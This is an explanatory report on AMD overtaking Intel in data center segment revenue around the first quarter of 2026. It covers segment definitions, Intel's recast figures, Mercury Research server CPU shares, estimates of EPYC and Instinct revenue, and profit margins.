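# AMD's lead over Intel in data center revenue, first quarter of 2026

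## What do AMD and Intel sell to data centers, and how do they report it?

Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) and Intel are American chip companies that have competed for decades to supply the processors in personal computers and in servers, the machines that fill data centers. In the first quarter of 2026, AMD's data center division had revenue of $5.8 billion and Intel's had $5.1 billion, which press accounts described as the first time AMD had led. Each division sells several kinds of chip, and the two companies differ in what they include in the division.

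### Server CPUs and accelerators

A server is a computer that does work for other computers over a network, such as storing a bank's records, delivering web pages or running a company's email. Its central processing unit, or server CPU, is the general-purpose processor that runs its operating system and programs. A server may run hundreds of programs at once, and they branch, wait for data and interrupt one another. Designers devote much of the chip to circuits that handle this irregular work efficiently, and they put many processing cores on each CPU, well over a hundred in the largest current models. AMD sells its server CPUs as EPYC, and Intel sells its as Xeon.

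An accelerator is a chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), that gives up most of that flexibility to do the bulk arithmetic of training and running AI models faster. Most of that arithmetic is multiplying very large tables of numbers. The individual multiplications do not depend on one another, so thousands of simple arithmetic units can work on them at the same time. AMD sells its data center accelerators under the name Instinct. Nvidia is the dominant supplier, and Intel acknowledges in its *Form 10-K* for 2025, its annual report to US securities regulators, that Nvidia's GPU systems have drawn the highest demand in the market.

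An accelerator, such as a GPU, needs a host CPU to start jobs, fetch and prepare data, and handle networking. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, described the customary ratio as one CPU for every four or eight GPUs, according to HotHardware (2026). Sales of the two kinds of chip are therefore linked, sometimes across companies. For example, Nvidia chose Intel's Xeon 6 as the host CPU for its DGX Rubin NVL8 AI system, according to Intel's first-quarter earnings release (Intel, 2026). Intel earns money on the Xeon in that system but not on the GPUs.

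EPYC and Xeon compete unusually directly because they share an instruction set, x86. An instruction set is the list of basic commands, such as adding two numbers or fetching a value from memory, that a processor can carry out. A tool called a compiler translates programmers' code into these commands, and the translated program runs only on chips that support the same instruction set. Software compiled for a Xeon will generally run on an EPYC without changes. Moving it to Arm, the main alternative in servers, means at least compiling and testing it again, and sometimes rewriting parts of it. Intel describes more than four decades of x86 software as a foundation of its business, but AMD's customers can use the same software.

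### Who buys the chips

The largest buyers are the hyperscalers, companies that run very large cloud data centers, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They use some of the processors for their own services and rent out the rest as "instances", virtual machines billed by the hour or the second. Kovar (2026), in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*, quotes Su's count of more than 540 instance types that run on fifth-generation EPYC alone. A hyperscaler usually buys from both companies. For example, AMD (2026) mentioned Google's H4D machines, which use EPYC processors, in its first-quarter release, and Intel mentioned Google's C4 and N4 machines, which use Xeon 6 processors, in its own. These customers are also rivals, and Intel lists Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft among the companies that develop custom chips for themselves.

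Ordinary businesses and public bodies mostly buy the two companies' data center chips through intermediaries. Intel sells directly to cloud companies and to server manufacturers, which in turn sell to corporations, smaller firms, telephone companies and governments. AMD was long weaker among businesses that run their own servers, but AMD (2026) told shareholders in March 2026 that the number of large businesses with EPYC processors on their premises had more than doubled in 2025, with major installations in finance, retail, car making and media.

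AI companies are the newest group, and their accelerator orders are so large that the parties state them in gigawatts of electric power the finished installations will draw. Meta plans to deploy up to 6 gigawatts of Instinct GPUs. In its second-quarter release, AMD (2026) announced an agreement with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for up to 2 gigawatts. These companies also need CPUs, and Kovar reports that Su said several of the largest model developers had picked AMD for "head nodes", the CPU machines that direct a group of accelerators.

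### Who makes them

AMD is a fabless company, meaning that it designs chips but owns no factories that produce the silicon. Its leading processors are made by TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), a foundry, which is a business that makes chips to order. AMD warns investors that outside manufacturers may not deliver its products on time, in sufficient quantity or with competitive technology.

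Intel designs its chips and makes most of them itself. Its fabrication plants, or fabs, build circuits on silicon discs called wafers. Its other plants cut the wafers apart, assemble the pieces into finished packages and test them. The three older Xeon generations that brought in most of Intel's data center product sales in 2025 were made with a process called Intel 7, which entered volume production in 2017. The computing parts of the newer Xeon 6 are made with a more advanced process, Intel 3. Intel buys from outside suppliers where it sees an advantage in cost, performance or schedule. It names TSMC, one of the main competitors of its foundry business, as a supplier of both parts and entire products.

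When demand jumps, AMD can ship only as many processors as TSMC can make for it, and it competes with other chip designers for TSMC's capacity. Intel is limited mainly by the capacity of its own fabs, which take years and billions of dollars to expand.

### What the two segments contain

Large American companies report their results by operating segment. A segment is a part of the business with its own revenue and costs, whose results the top decision maker regularly reviews when deciding where to put money and people. At Intel, the chief executive makes these decisions using each segment's revenue and operating income, according to Intel's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to regulators. Segments follow the way a company manages itself, so AMD and Intel don't have to group the same products together.

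AMD's three segments are Data Center, Client and Gaming, and Embedded. Intel must report three segments separately: the Client Computing Group, which sells mainly PC processors; Data Center and AI (DCAI); and Intel Foundry, which runs the factories. The table's product lists come from AMD's segment footnote and Intel's description of DCAI.

| Kind of product | AMD's Data Center segment | Intel's DCAI |
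|---|---|---|
| Server CPUs | EPYC | Xeon |
| Accelerators | Instinct GPUs, and chips that combine CPU and GPU cores | AI accelerators; new data center GPUs in development |
| Networking | Network cards for AI systems; data processing units | Ethernet controllers and adapters; infrastructure processing units |
| Reconfigurable chips | FPGAs and related products for data centers | None |
| Chips designed for one customer | None listed; "semi-custom" chips belong to Client and Gaming | Custom ASICs |

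A data processing unit is a programmable chip that handles routine network traffic in place of the server's CPU, and Intel's infrastructure processing unit does much the same job. An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) is a chip whose circuits the customer can reconfigure after buying it. An ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit) is a chip designed for one fixed purpose.

The most important difference between the two companies' data center segments is in accelerators. AMD was shipping Instinct GPUs in growing volume in early 2026 and credited them, along with EPYC, for its segment's growth. Intel had an accelerator line called Gaudi, but it was still developing the GPUs its revised AI strategy depends on, starting with one code-named Crescent Island. A smaller difference is in reconfigurable chips, or FPGAs. AMD counts its data center FPGAs in the segment, whereas Intel reported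 its FPGA business, Altera, under "all other" until it sold 51% of Altera in September 2025.

A processor's brand name doesn't always show which segment its revenue belongs to. Intel announced its Xeon 600 processors for workstations, which are powerful desktop machines, as part of its client range, so their revenue presumably falls outside DCAI.

Both companies have also changed their segments over time. In the first quarter of 2025, Intel moved its Network and Edge Group into its client and data center segments and recalculated its earlier results to match (Intel, 2025, third-quarter release). These recalculated results are called recast figures, and they leave an old quarter with two revenue numbers, the one Intel first announced and the recast one. AMD reorganized at the same time, but it only merged its Client and Gaming segments, according to *Segment Reporting*, a note in its annual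 accounts.

DCAI revenue includes only sales to outside customers, so Intel's ownership of factories does not inflate it. Intel Foundry separately records what it charges Intel's product segments, at prices meant to approximate market prices, and Intel excludes those internal sales from the company's total revenue. Only $174 million of Foundry's $5.4 billion in revenue in the first quarter of 2026 came from outside Intel.

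Profit is harder to compare because Intel reports its factories' results in a separate segment, Foundry, so that its product segments resemble a fabless company. DCAI had operating income of $1.5 billion, or 31% of its revenue, and AMD's Data Center segment had $1.6 billion, or 28%. DCAI's figure excludes the factories' loss, which was $2.4 billion that quarter on PC and server chips together. AMD has no equivalent segment because its supplier, TSMC, bears the costs and keeps the profits of running the fabs.

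### What the releases leave out

In its first-quarter earnings release, each company reported one revenue number for its data center segment and gave no dollar figure for server CPUs.

Intel's quarterly report gives enough detail to estimate its server CPU revenue. Intel reported DCAI revenue of $5,052 million, including $935 million from "other" products, which leaves about $4.1 billion of server revenue. That is probably close to what Intel earned from server CPUs, though perhaps not identical. The Xeon line also includes network processors, and Intel attributed the growth of the "other" category mainly to networking customers, so that category may include some Xeons.

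AMD's release doesn't include the figures needed for such a subtraction. On the earnings call, AMD (2026) said its data center AI business grew by "a significant double-digit percentage". That could mean almost anything from 20% to 99%, and there is no starting amount to apply it to. Any dollar figure for EPYC alone in that quarter has to rest on other evidence or an estimate.

Both companies' first quarters ran from December 28, 2025, to March 28, 2026, so the two revenue figures cover the same 13 weeks. Intel published its results on April 23 and AMD on May 5.

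### Units, revenue and price

Segment revenue shows which division took in more money, but analysts use narrower measures to judge who leads in server processors. Unit share is a company's percentage of all server processors shipped in a period, and revenue share is its percentage of the money spent on them. Average selling price is a company's server processor revenue divided by the number of server processors it shipped.

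Suppose two invented companies, North and South, supply the whole market. North ships 60 processors at $1,000 each, for $60,000 in revenue, and South ships 40 at an average of $2,000, for $80,000. North has 60% of the units but only 43% of the $140,000 in total revenue, and South has the other 57%. Unit share and revenue share differ only because the companies' average prices differ. South's average price is 1.43 times the market average of $1,400, so its revenue share is 1.43 times its unit share. The same relation holds in any market, so dividing a company's revenue share by its unit share gives its average price relative to the market average.

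The average selling price can rise without anyone raising prices. Suppose South's 40 processors were 20 small ones at $1,000 and 20 large ones at $3,000. If its customers buy 10 small ones and 30 large ones next quarter, the average rises from $2,000 to $2,500, even though neither price has changed.

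## Was the first quarter of 2026 the first time AMD led?

AMD's Data Center segment had already brought in more revenue than Intel's DCAI in the third and fourth quarters of 2025, so the first quarter of 2026 was its third consecutive lead. On the figures Intel published before it reorganized its segments in 2025, AMD first led in the third quarter of 2024, which the press also called a first.

### The figures for the quarter

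AMD reported Data Center revenue of $5,775 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 57% from $3,674 million a year earlier. Intel reported $5,052 million for its Data Center and AI segment (DCAI), up 22% from $4,126 million. AMD was ahead by $723 million, or 14% of Intel's figure, after trailing by $452 million a year before. AMD passed Intel because its quarterly data center revenue grew by $2.1 billion over the year, while Intel's grew by $0.9 billion.

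Intel still had higher total revenue, at $13.6 billion against AMD's $10.3 billion. Most of the difference came from personal computers, where Intel's client segment took in $7.7 billion and AMD's PC business took in $2.9 billion. Data center products made up 56% of AMD's revenue and 37% of Intel's.

### Two reports of a first

In May 2026, Liang reported in *AMD overtakes Intel in data center revenue*, an article for the Taipei technology news service DIGITIMES, that AMD had first passed Intel in the first quarter of 2026. Liang linked the change to agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks in many steps by calling programs and tools, and said these systems were reviving demand for x86 server CPUs.

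In November 2024, the same news service had already reported that AMD was ahead for the first time. DIGITIMES's *AMD hits record server market share in 3Q24* (2024) put AMD's data center revenue for the third quarter of 2024 at $3.549 billion, just ahead of Intel's $3.3 billion. TechRadar's *AMD just outsold Intel in the data center space* (2024) gave the same figures, credited them to the research firm SemiAnalysis, and also called this AMD's first lead.

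Both 2024 reports matched the figures the two companies had published by then, but TechRadar wrongly wrote that AMD had overtaken Intel in data center CPUs. AMD's $3.549 billion also included its Instinct accelerators, whose sales were growing quickly. In server processors alone, AMD was well behind, with 33.9% of revenue according to a Mercury Research estimate that DIGITIMES quoted.

AMD was already ahead of Intel in the last two quarters of 2025, so the report that it first took the lead in 2026 is wrong. An earlier report dated the first lead to 2024. Intel has since changed what DCAI contains and recalculated its old results, which erased the 2024 lead but not the lead in late 2025.

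### How Intel's recast erased the 2024 lead

Through 2024, Intel reported its Network and Edge Group as a separate segment. The group sold chips for telephone networks, networking equipment and computers outside the data center. In early 2025, Intel split the group between the client segment and DCAI and made some smaller changes to its segments.

Companies recast old quarters so that growth rates compare the same businesses. Under the new definition, DCAI's revenue fell 1%, from $4,141 million in the third quarter of 2024 to $4,117 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to segment tables that Intel published in 2025. Comparing the 2025 figure with the $3.3 billion that Intel first reported for the 2024 quarter would instead show growth of about 25%, nearly all of it due to the reorganization.

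The recast added roughly $0.8 billion to DCAI's revenue for the third quarter of 2024. AMD's data center revenue stayed at $3,549 million, so its lead of about $250 million became a deficit of $592 million. Intel's total revenue for that quarter remained $13.3 billion.

For the fourth quarter of 2024, too, Intel first reported DCAI revenue below AMD's, at about $3.4 billion against $3,859 million. It now reports $4,351 million for that quarter, $492 million more than AMD.

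Someone who read only each new release when it came out would therefore have seen AMD lead twice in 2024 and Intel retake the lead in early 2025. Intel's DCAI revenue fell 5% in the first quarter of 2025 on a constant definition, but those releases showed it growing by about a fifth, from $3.4 billion to $4.1 billion.

The recast figures are better for comparing the two companies over time because they use one definition of DCAI for every quarter. It is less clear whether they also give a fairer picture of 2024. AMD counts network cards and data processing units in its own segment, so leaving Intel's networking products out of DCAI favored AMD. But some of the products Intel moved into DCAI are used in equipment outside data centers. The 2024 reports of an AMD lead were accurate when published, but Intel's later releases show Intel ahead for the same quarter.

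### Nine quarters side by side

The table gives segment revenue in millions of dollars. The last two columns use Intel's current segments, and a minus sign means Intel was ahead. The companies' quarters ended on the same dates, so each row compares revenue over the same weeks.

| Quarter | AMD Data Center | Intel DCAI, as first reported | Intel DCAI, current segments | AMD minus Intel | Gap as share of DCAI |
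|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 3,549 | about 3,300 | 4,141 | −592 | −14% |
| Q4 2024 | 3,859 | about 3,400 | 4,351 | −492 | −11% |
| Q1 2025 | 3,674 | 4,126 | 4,126 | −452 | −11% |
| Q2 2025 | 3,240 | 3,939 | 3,939 | −699 | −18% |
| Q3 2025 | 4,341 | 4,117 | 4,117 | +224 | +5% |
| Q4 2025 | 5,380 | 4,737 | 4,737 | +643 | +14% |
| Q1 2026 | 5,775 | 5,052 | 5,052 | +723 | +14% |
| Q2 2026 | 6,718 | about 6,270 | about 6,270 | about +450 | +7% |
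| Q3 2026 | 8,546 | about 7,320 | about 7,320 | about +1,230 | +17% |

Intel's figure for the second quarter of 2025 is DCAI's full-year total of $16,919 million minus the other three quarters. For the second quarter of 2026, Intel (2026) gave a rounded $6.3 billion and growth of 59%, which together put the exact number between about $6,250 million and $6,283 million.

Under the companies' current reporting segments, AMD was behind in the first four quarters and ahead in the next five. It first led in the third quarter of 2025, when its revenue rose by $1.1 billion from the previous quarter and Intel's rose by less than $0.2 billion. Part of AMD's increase was a recovery from a poor second quarter, when the US government imposed export controls on the Instinct MI308, a data center GPU. AMD (2025) attributed the third quarter's year-over-year growth to its fifth-generation EPYC processors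 and newer MI350 GPUs, and reported no revenue from MI308 shipments to China that quarter.

AMD had not led Intel earlier either. In the first half of 2024, AMD's Data Center segment took in $5,171 million, while Intel's DCAI segment took in $7,633 million under Intel's current segment definitions. DIGITIMES described AMD's $3,549 million in the third quarter of 2024 as a record, so its data center revenue was lower in every quarter before that.

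### Does any definition make the claim true?

The date of AMD's first lead depends on which products DCAI includes. Removing products lowers Intel's data center revenue and moves AMD's first lead earlier, as Intel's original figures for 2024 do, so a narrower definition can't put the first lead in 2026.

Counting data center FPGAs for both companies could move AMD's first lead to the fourth quarter of 2025, which is still one quarter too early for the claim. AMD includes these chips in its data center segment, but Intel's equivalent business, Altera, was outside DCAI until its sale in September 2025. Revenue in Intel's "all other" category, which had included Altera, fell from $993 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $574 million in the fourth. The drop suggests Altera had been bringing in roughly $400 million a quarter from all its markets, though the category also includes other businesses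 whose sales vary. If data centers accounted for more than half of Altera's sales, adding those sales to DCAI would cancel AMD's $224 million lead in the third quarter. AMD would then have first led in the fourth quarter, when it was $643 million ahead and Intel no longer had Altera's revenue to add.

The four quarters that ended in March 2026 were the first four-quarter period in which AMD led on current segments, with revenue of $18,736 million to Intel's $17,845 million. For 2025 as a whole, Intel was slightly ahead, with $16,919 million to the $16,635 million that AMD reported. Liang's statement was about the first quarter of 2026 alone, however, and it is wrong on both the original and the recast figures.

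AMD first passed Intel in the third quarter of 2025, when DCAI's revenue was slightly lower than a year before. Dating the lead to early 2026 makes it easy to attribute it to the surge of interest in agentic AI that spring. The new demand may well have enlarged AMD's lead in 2026, but the lead began before the surge, so its original causes must date from 2025 or earlier.

### How the gap has moved since

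AMD's lead grew unevenly, from $224 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $643 million in the fourth and $723 million in the first quarter of 2026. Between the last two quarters, the lead hardly changed as a share of DCAI's revenue, because both segments grew at similar rates.

AMD's lead shrank to about $450 million, or 7%, in the second quarter of 2026. Revenue at Intel's DCAI rose by about $1.2 billion from the previous quarter, while AMD's rose by $0.9 billion. Compared with a year earlier, AMD still grew faster, by 107% against Intel's 59%. AMD's rate was so high partly because export controls had hurt its revenue in the second quarter of 2025.

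AMD's lead over Intel was the largest so far in the third quarter of 2026. Its data center revenue reached $8,546 million, according to Centrum.cz's *AMD* (2026), almost double that of a year earlier. Aktiencheck's *AMD* (2026) reports that AMD attributed the increase to demand for EPYC and the launch of its Instinct MI450 GPUs. Revenue in Intel's DCAI segment grew by 78%, according to The Daily Upside's *AMD Passes Silicon Market Stress Test, Nearly Doubles Data Center Sales*, which brought it to about $7.32 billion. AMD was ahead by about $1.23 billion, or 17%.

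That lead was more than five times the lead of a year earlier in dollars, but only about three times as large as a percentage of DCAI's revenue, because DCAI's revenue had grown by more than 75%. Since the MI450 was one of the two reasons AMD gave, some of the increase in the lead came from accelerators, a business in which Intel had little to sell.

Intel's total revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was still higher, at $16.5 billion against AMD's $13.4 billion. AMD may pass Intel in the fourth quarter, for which AMD forecast about $17 billion, plus or minus 3%, and Intel forecast $15 billion to $16 billion. Even the low end of AMD's range is above the high end of Intel's. The Daily Upside reports that Intel's executives blamed their weak forecast on the PC market, where rising memory prices were hurting manufacturers.

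### Operating profit

Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of making products and running the business, before interest and taxes. The table shows it in millions of dollars using Intel's current segments, with each product segment's profit as a share of its revenue in brackets.

| Quarter | AMD Data Center | Intel DCAI | Intel Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 1,041 (29%) | 381 (9%) | −5,799 |
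| Q4 2024 | 1,157 (30%) | 374 (9%) | −2,249 |
| Q1 2025 | 932 (25%) | 575 (14%) | −2,320 |
| Q2 2025 | −155 (−5%) | 633 (16%) | −3,168 |
| Q3 2025 | 1,074 (25%) | 964 (23%) | −2,321 |
| Q4 2025 | 1,752 (33%) | 1,250 (26%) | −2,509 |
| Q1 2026 | 1,599 (28%) | 1,542 (31%) | −2,437 |

AMD's Data Center segment made a larger profit than DCAI in six of these seven quarters, including three in which DCAI had higher revenue. The exception was the second quarter of 2025, when AMD recorded $800 million in inventory and related charges because of export controls on the MI308. Without those charges, the segment would have made a profit of about $645 million, almost the same as DCAI. AMD reversed some inventory charges of this kind in the fourth quarter of 2025, which raised its profit that quarter. This partly explains why profit fell in the next quarter even though revenue rose.

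AMD went from trailing Intel in revenue to leading by $723 million, while its profit lead shrank from $660 million to $57 million. The margin of Intel's DCAI segment more than tripled. In the first quarter of 2026, DCAI's revenue was $926 million higher than a year earlier and its costs fell slightly, from $3,551 million to $3,510 million, so all of the additional revenue became profit.

The two margins are not directly comparable, mainly because DCAI pays Intel Foundry roughly market prices and Foundry's losses stay outside DCAI. Suppose a server processor costs Foundry $140 to make and the market price for that work is $100. DCAI records a cost of $100, and Foundry records the other $40 as a loss. DCAI's margin therefore indicates how profitable Intel's server products would be if Intel bought its chips at market prices, not what Intel as a whole earns from designing, making and selling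 them.

There is no exact way to correct for this, because Foundry's loss covers PC chips as well as server chips, and presumably also the cost of preparing future manufacturing processes. As a rough illustration, if the loss of $2,437 million in the first quarter of 2026 were divided between Intel's two product segments in proportion to their revenue, DCAI's share would be about $960 million. Its profit would fall to about $580 million, or 11% of revenue, compared with AMD's $1,599 million. AMD's reported lead in profit was so small that charging DCAI with 3% of Foundry's loss would more than double the lead.

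A similar correction applies to AMD, because TSMC keeps the profit from manufacturing AMD's chips. A comparison of the whole chain, from factory to finished processor, would add TSMC's profit on those chips to AMD's result and Foundry's loss on server chips to DCAI's. Both adjustments would widen the gap between the two results.

Both companies also exclude some costs from their segment results. In the first quarter of 2026, AMD excluded $1,036 million, mainly employees' stock awards and the gradual write-off of assets from past acquisitions. Intel excluded $5,080 million, most of it restructuring and other charges, chiefly a write-down at Mobileye, its driver-assistance business. These costs have little to do with server chip sales that quarter, but they explain how Intel could report a healthy profit in DCAI and a company-wide operating loss of $3.1 billion.

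By the third quarter of 2026, DCAI's operating profit had reached about $3 billion, according to The Daily Upside. That was about 41% of its revenue and roughly twice its profit two quarters earlier. AMD's Data Center profit can be estimated from its company-wide operating profit before stock awards and similar items, which was $3,923 million, according to Centrum.cz. In each of the four preceding quarters, that measure was within $30 million of the combined profit of AMD's three segments. If the PC, gaming and embedded businesses together earned about what they had in the second quarter, $968 million, the Data Center segment earned about $2.9 billion, or 34% of its revenue. On that estimate, DCAI earned about as much as AMD's segment on $1.2 billion less revenue, though DCAI's profit excluded its factory losses, which were still recorded elsewhere.

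## Does AMD also lead in server processors alone?

Intel still earned more than AMD from server CPUs in the first quarter of 2026 and shipped about twice as many. AMD had 46.2% of the revenue and 33.2% of the units, and Intel had the rest, according to Mercury Research, a firm that tracks processor shipments. AMD's data center segment had more revenue than Intel's because it also sells accelerators and other chips.

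### What Mercury Research counts

Mercury estimates how many x86 processors AMD and Intel ship each quarter. Its figures measure shipments into the supply chain, not machines in use, according to TechSpot (2026). Those processors can take months to reach buyers in finished systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel reclaims overall CPU market share for the first time since 2025* (2026). A company's share can therefore rise simply because its customers are building up stock.

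The server category includes chips for networking and storage equipment as well as data center processors, according to TechRadar's *CPU shipments fall as consumers pay the cost for price rises* (2026). It excludes Arm processors, which Mercury estimates separately. Mercury warns that its Arm numbers are less certain because there is no centralized revenue reporting for those chips. This suggests that it relies on AMD's and Intel's published results for x86. But AMD doesn't publish its server CPU revenue, so part of the x86 estimate must rest on judgment too.

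The estimates also change after publication. AMD's unit share for the fourth quarter of 2025 was first reported as 28.8%, for example in ETN's Finnish report *AMD vie nyt vauhdilla markkinaosuuksia Inteliltä*, but three months later the figure for that quarter was 30.0%. Tom's Hardware's *AMD reaches 46% of server x86 CPU revenue* (2026) compared the first quarter of 2026 with the earlier figure, which makes AMD's gain look like 4.4 percentage points instead of about 3.3.

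The revenue shares need more caution than the unit shares because AMD calculates them itself from Mercury's data, according to a footnote to the summary table reproduced in *AMD’s EPYC Steamrolls the Server Market With Record 46.2% Revenue Share* (Mujtaba, 2026). AMD's reported revenue growth allows a rough check. AMD's revenue share rose from 39.5% to 46.2% in a year, so the ratio of its server CPU revenue to Intel's must have risen by about 32%. If Intel's server CPU revenue grew 22%, like its whole data center segment, AMD's grew about 60%. AMD told investors that its server CPU revenue had grown by more than 50%, which is compatible with this estimate but doesn't closely confirm it.

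### The price gap

The table shows AMD's share of x86 server processors. The last column is AMD's average price divided by Intel's, calculated from the two shares. HotHardware's *AMD Data Center Server Market Share Hits New High* gives the revenue share for the second quarter of 2025, and the third-quarter revenue share is calculated from the change that ETN reported.

| Quarter | AMD's unit share | AMD's revenue share | AMD's average price ÷ Intel's |
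|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 27.2% | 39.5% | 1.7 |
| Q2 2025 | 27.3% | 41% | 1.9 |
| Q3 2025 | 27.8% | 39.5% | 1.7 |
| Q4 2025 | 30.0% | 41.3% | 1.6 |
| Q1 2026 | 33.2% | 46.2% | 1.7 |

In the first quarter of 2026, AMD's server processors sold on average for about 1.7 times as much as Intel's. AMD's average price was 1.39 times the market average (46.2/33.2), and Intel's was 0.81 times (53.8/66.8).

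AMD's revenue share rose from a year earlier because it shipped a larger share of the processors, at roughly the same price relative to Intel's. Intel's server shipments were about flat over the year while AMD's rose strongly, according to the Mercury report quoted in HotHardware's *AMD Hits Record X86 CPU Market Share As Intel Supply Stalls* (2026). If Intel's shipments were exactly flat, the change in unit share means that AMD shipped about a third more processors than in the first quarter of 2025.

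Tom's Hardware attributes much of the gap in average price to the popularity of EPYC models with many cores, which cost more. The ratio of 1.7 therefore doesn't mean that AMD charges 70% more for an equivalent chip. New generations also raise AMD's average, since each has offered more cores than the last. On its first-quarter call, AMD said that its newest generation, the fifth, had passed half of its revenue. Intel earned most of its data center product revenue in 2025 from three older generations.

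Intel's average also includes many small chips. Mercury publishes a narrower count that compares EPYC only with Xeon SP, Intel's mainstream server line. TechRadar reports that in the second quarter of 2026, AMD had 34.5% of all server units but 46.4% on the narrower count. The gap reflects how many chips the narrower count leaves out.

Suppose the two companies shipped 1,000 server processors in total, 345 from AMD and 655 from Intel. If all of AMD's were EPYC chips, which made up 46.4% of combined EPYC and Xeon SP shipments, those two lines would total about 744 chips, including about 399 Xeon SPs. The remaining 256 or so, about 39% of Intel's shipments, would be Intel chips outside its mainstream Xeon SP line.

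These chips could account for most of the price gap. Their average prices aren't published. If they sold for a quarter of the price of a Xeon SP and made up the same 39% of Intel's units in the first quarter, Intel's average price would be about 71% of the Xeon SP price, and an EPYC would have brought in only about 1.2 times as much as a Xeon SP. If the small chips were nearly free, the ratio would be about 1.05. The closer their price is to that of a Xeon SP, the more of the gap must come from other causes, such as core counts.

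Intel's share of server revenue was 7.6 percentage points higher than AMD's, a gap equal to 14% of Intel's server revenue. If Intel's smaller chips brought in more than that 14%, AMD was already ahead in revenue from mainstream server processors. The smaller chips made up 39% of Intel's units, so they would reach 14% of its revenue at about a quarter of the Xeon SP price, as assumed above. AMD may well have been level with Intel in the part of the market where EPYC and Xeon compete most directly, but the available figures aren't enough to tell.

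### How much of AMD's segment was EPYC?

Mercury's revenue shares and Intel's accounts together put an upper limit on EPYC revenue. AMD had 46.2% of server processor revenue and Intel had 53.8%, so AMD earned about 86 cents for every dollar Intel earned. Intel's DCAI segment had revenue of $5,052 million. If all of that had come from Xeon, AMD's server processor revenue would have been about $4.3 billion. AMD's data center segment had revenue of $5,775 million, so at least $1.4 billion came from Instinct and other products.

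This ceiling depends on three assumptions:

- The 46.2% is right. Each percentage point of error moves the ceiling by about $175 million.
- Mercury's shipments and the companies' revenue fall in the same quarter.
- Every Intel chip that Mercury counts as a server processor belongs to DCAI. Intel reports some Xeons for workstations elsewhere, and if Mercury counts any of them, the ceiling is too low.

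AMD's actual server processor revenue was almost certainly below the ceiling, because only about $4.1 billion of DCAI's revenue came from servers. Multiplying that by 0.859 gives about $3.5 billion for AMD. Dolphin Research, which publishes investment analysis, estimated about $3.3 billion.

| Basis for the estimate, Q1 2026 | AMD's server CPUs | Rest of AMD's segment |
|---|---|---|
| All of DCAI counted as Xeon (ceiling) | $4.3 billion | $1.4 billion |
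| Only Intel's server revenue counted | $3.5 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Dolphin Research | $3.3 billion | $2.5 billion |

On the middle estimate, AMD earned about $0.6 billion less than Intel from server processors but about $1.3 billion more from everything else, which gives AMD its $0.7 billion lead in segment revenue.

Dolphin's figure of $3.3 billion is slightly lower than Mercury's data would suggest. With Intel at $4.1 billion, it would give AMD 44.5% of server revenue instead of 46.2%. Sharma (2026), in *AMD postQ*, reported second-quarter server revenue of $3.9 billion, using data from Visible Alpha, a service that compiles analysts' estimates. On AMD's first-quarter call, a UBS analyst had calculated that the company's forecast implied growth of 25% to 30% from the first quarter. Together, these figures imply first-quarter server revenue of $3.0 billion to $3.1 billion, which would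 lower AMD's share further, to about 42% or 43% of the two companies' combined server revenue.

These estimates differ slightly, but none puts AMD's server CPU revenue above Intel's. The differences suggest that the 46.2% figure may be a little too high, or that it covers a slightly different set of chips from Intel's server revenue.

For the second quarter, Sharma put data center GPU revenue at $2.8 billion, or 42% of the AMD segment's $6.7 billion, and server revenue at 58%. The two shares add up to 100%, so the analysts must have either counted networking chips and FPGAs in one of the categories or ignored those products as too small to matter.

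GPUs had made up about the same share of the segment's revenue for some time. S&P Global (2026) reported a consensus forecast that AMD's data center GPU revenue would grow 114% to $15 billion in 2026. That implies about $7.0 billion in 2025, also 42% of the segment. In the third quarter of 2024, when AMD led on Intel's original figures, GPUs brought in more than $1.5 billion of its $3.5 billion in data center revenue, according to *AMD beats Intel for the first time in datacenter revenue* (2024) by TechInsights, a semiconductor research firm. TechInsights credited that lead mainly to accelerators. Intel then expected to miss its target of $500 million in accelerator sales for the whole year.

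EPYC and Instinct have therefore grown at similar rates since then. EPYC, the larger business, brought AMD's server processor revenue close enough to Intel's that adding Instinct's revenue put AMD's whole data center segment ahead.

### Did sales to China affect the quarter?

US export controls have made AMD's accelerator sales to China irregular, which can distort comparisons between single quarters, but these sales had little effect on the first quarter of 2026. AMD's forecast for the quarter included about $100 million from its MI308 GPU in China, according to Constellation Research's *AMD's Q4 data center, PC revenue drives results*. On the call in May, AMD's chief financial officer, Jean Hu, described China revenue in the quarter as "not material". Even the full $100 million would have been a small part of AMD's $723 million lead.

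AMD led Intel by $643 million in the fourth quarter of 2025, when it reported about $390 million of MI308 revenue from China. Without those sales, the lead would have been about $250 million, close to the $224 million of the third quarter, when AMD sold no MI308s to China. The lead seems to have grown only slightly from the fourth quarter to the first quarter of 2026, but excluding MI308 sales to China, it grew from about $250 million to at least $620 million.

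AMD's data center AI revenue fell modestly from the fourth quarter to the first, and the company attributed the decline to lower sales in China. Dolphin Research had estimated fourth-quarter AI GPU revenue at about $2.4 billion, or $2.0 billion without China. Chinese sales fell by roughly $300 million to $400 million, so if the total fell by less than that, Instinct revenue outside China grew. Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon asked about this on the call and suspected that it hadn't grown. Hu repeated that the China revenue was not material and didn't answer the question.

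Server CPUs are the more likely source of the underlying increase. Dolphin Research estimated that AMD's server CPU revenue rose 15% from the fourth quarter to the first, which would be a little over $400 million, slightly more than the whole segment's growth of $395 million.

### Has AMD passed 50% since then?

AMD's share of server units reached 34.5% in the second quarter of 2026 and 35.5% in the third, both records. Jon Peddie Research, another firm that tracks the market, counted 8.13 million server processors in the third quarter. Applying Mercury's 35.5% share to that total gives about 2.9 million for AMD and 5.2 million for Intel. These estimates are rough because Mercury and Jon Peddie Research use different definitions (TechRadar, *Intel claims CPU top spot for the first time*, 2026).

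If only EPYC and Xeon SP processors are counted, AMD had 46.8% of units in the third quarter, according to Tom's Hardware. Its share rose only 0.4 points from the second quarter, after rising an average of 3 points in each of the previous three quarters, so it must have had about 37% a year earlier. Dean McCarron, Mercury's principal analyst, thinks Intel slowed AMD's gains by shipping many more Xeon SP processors.

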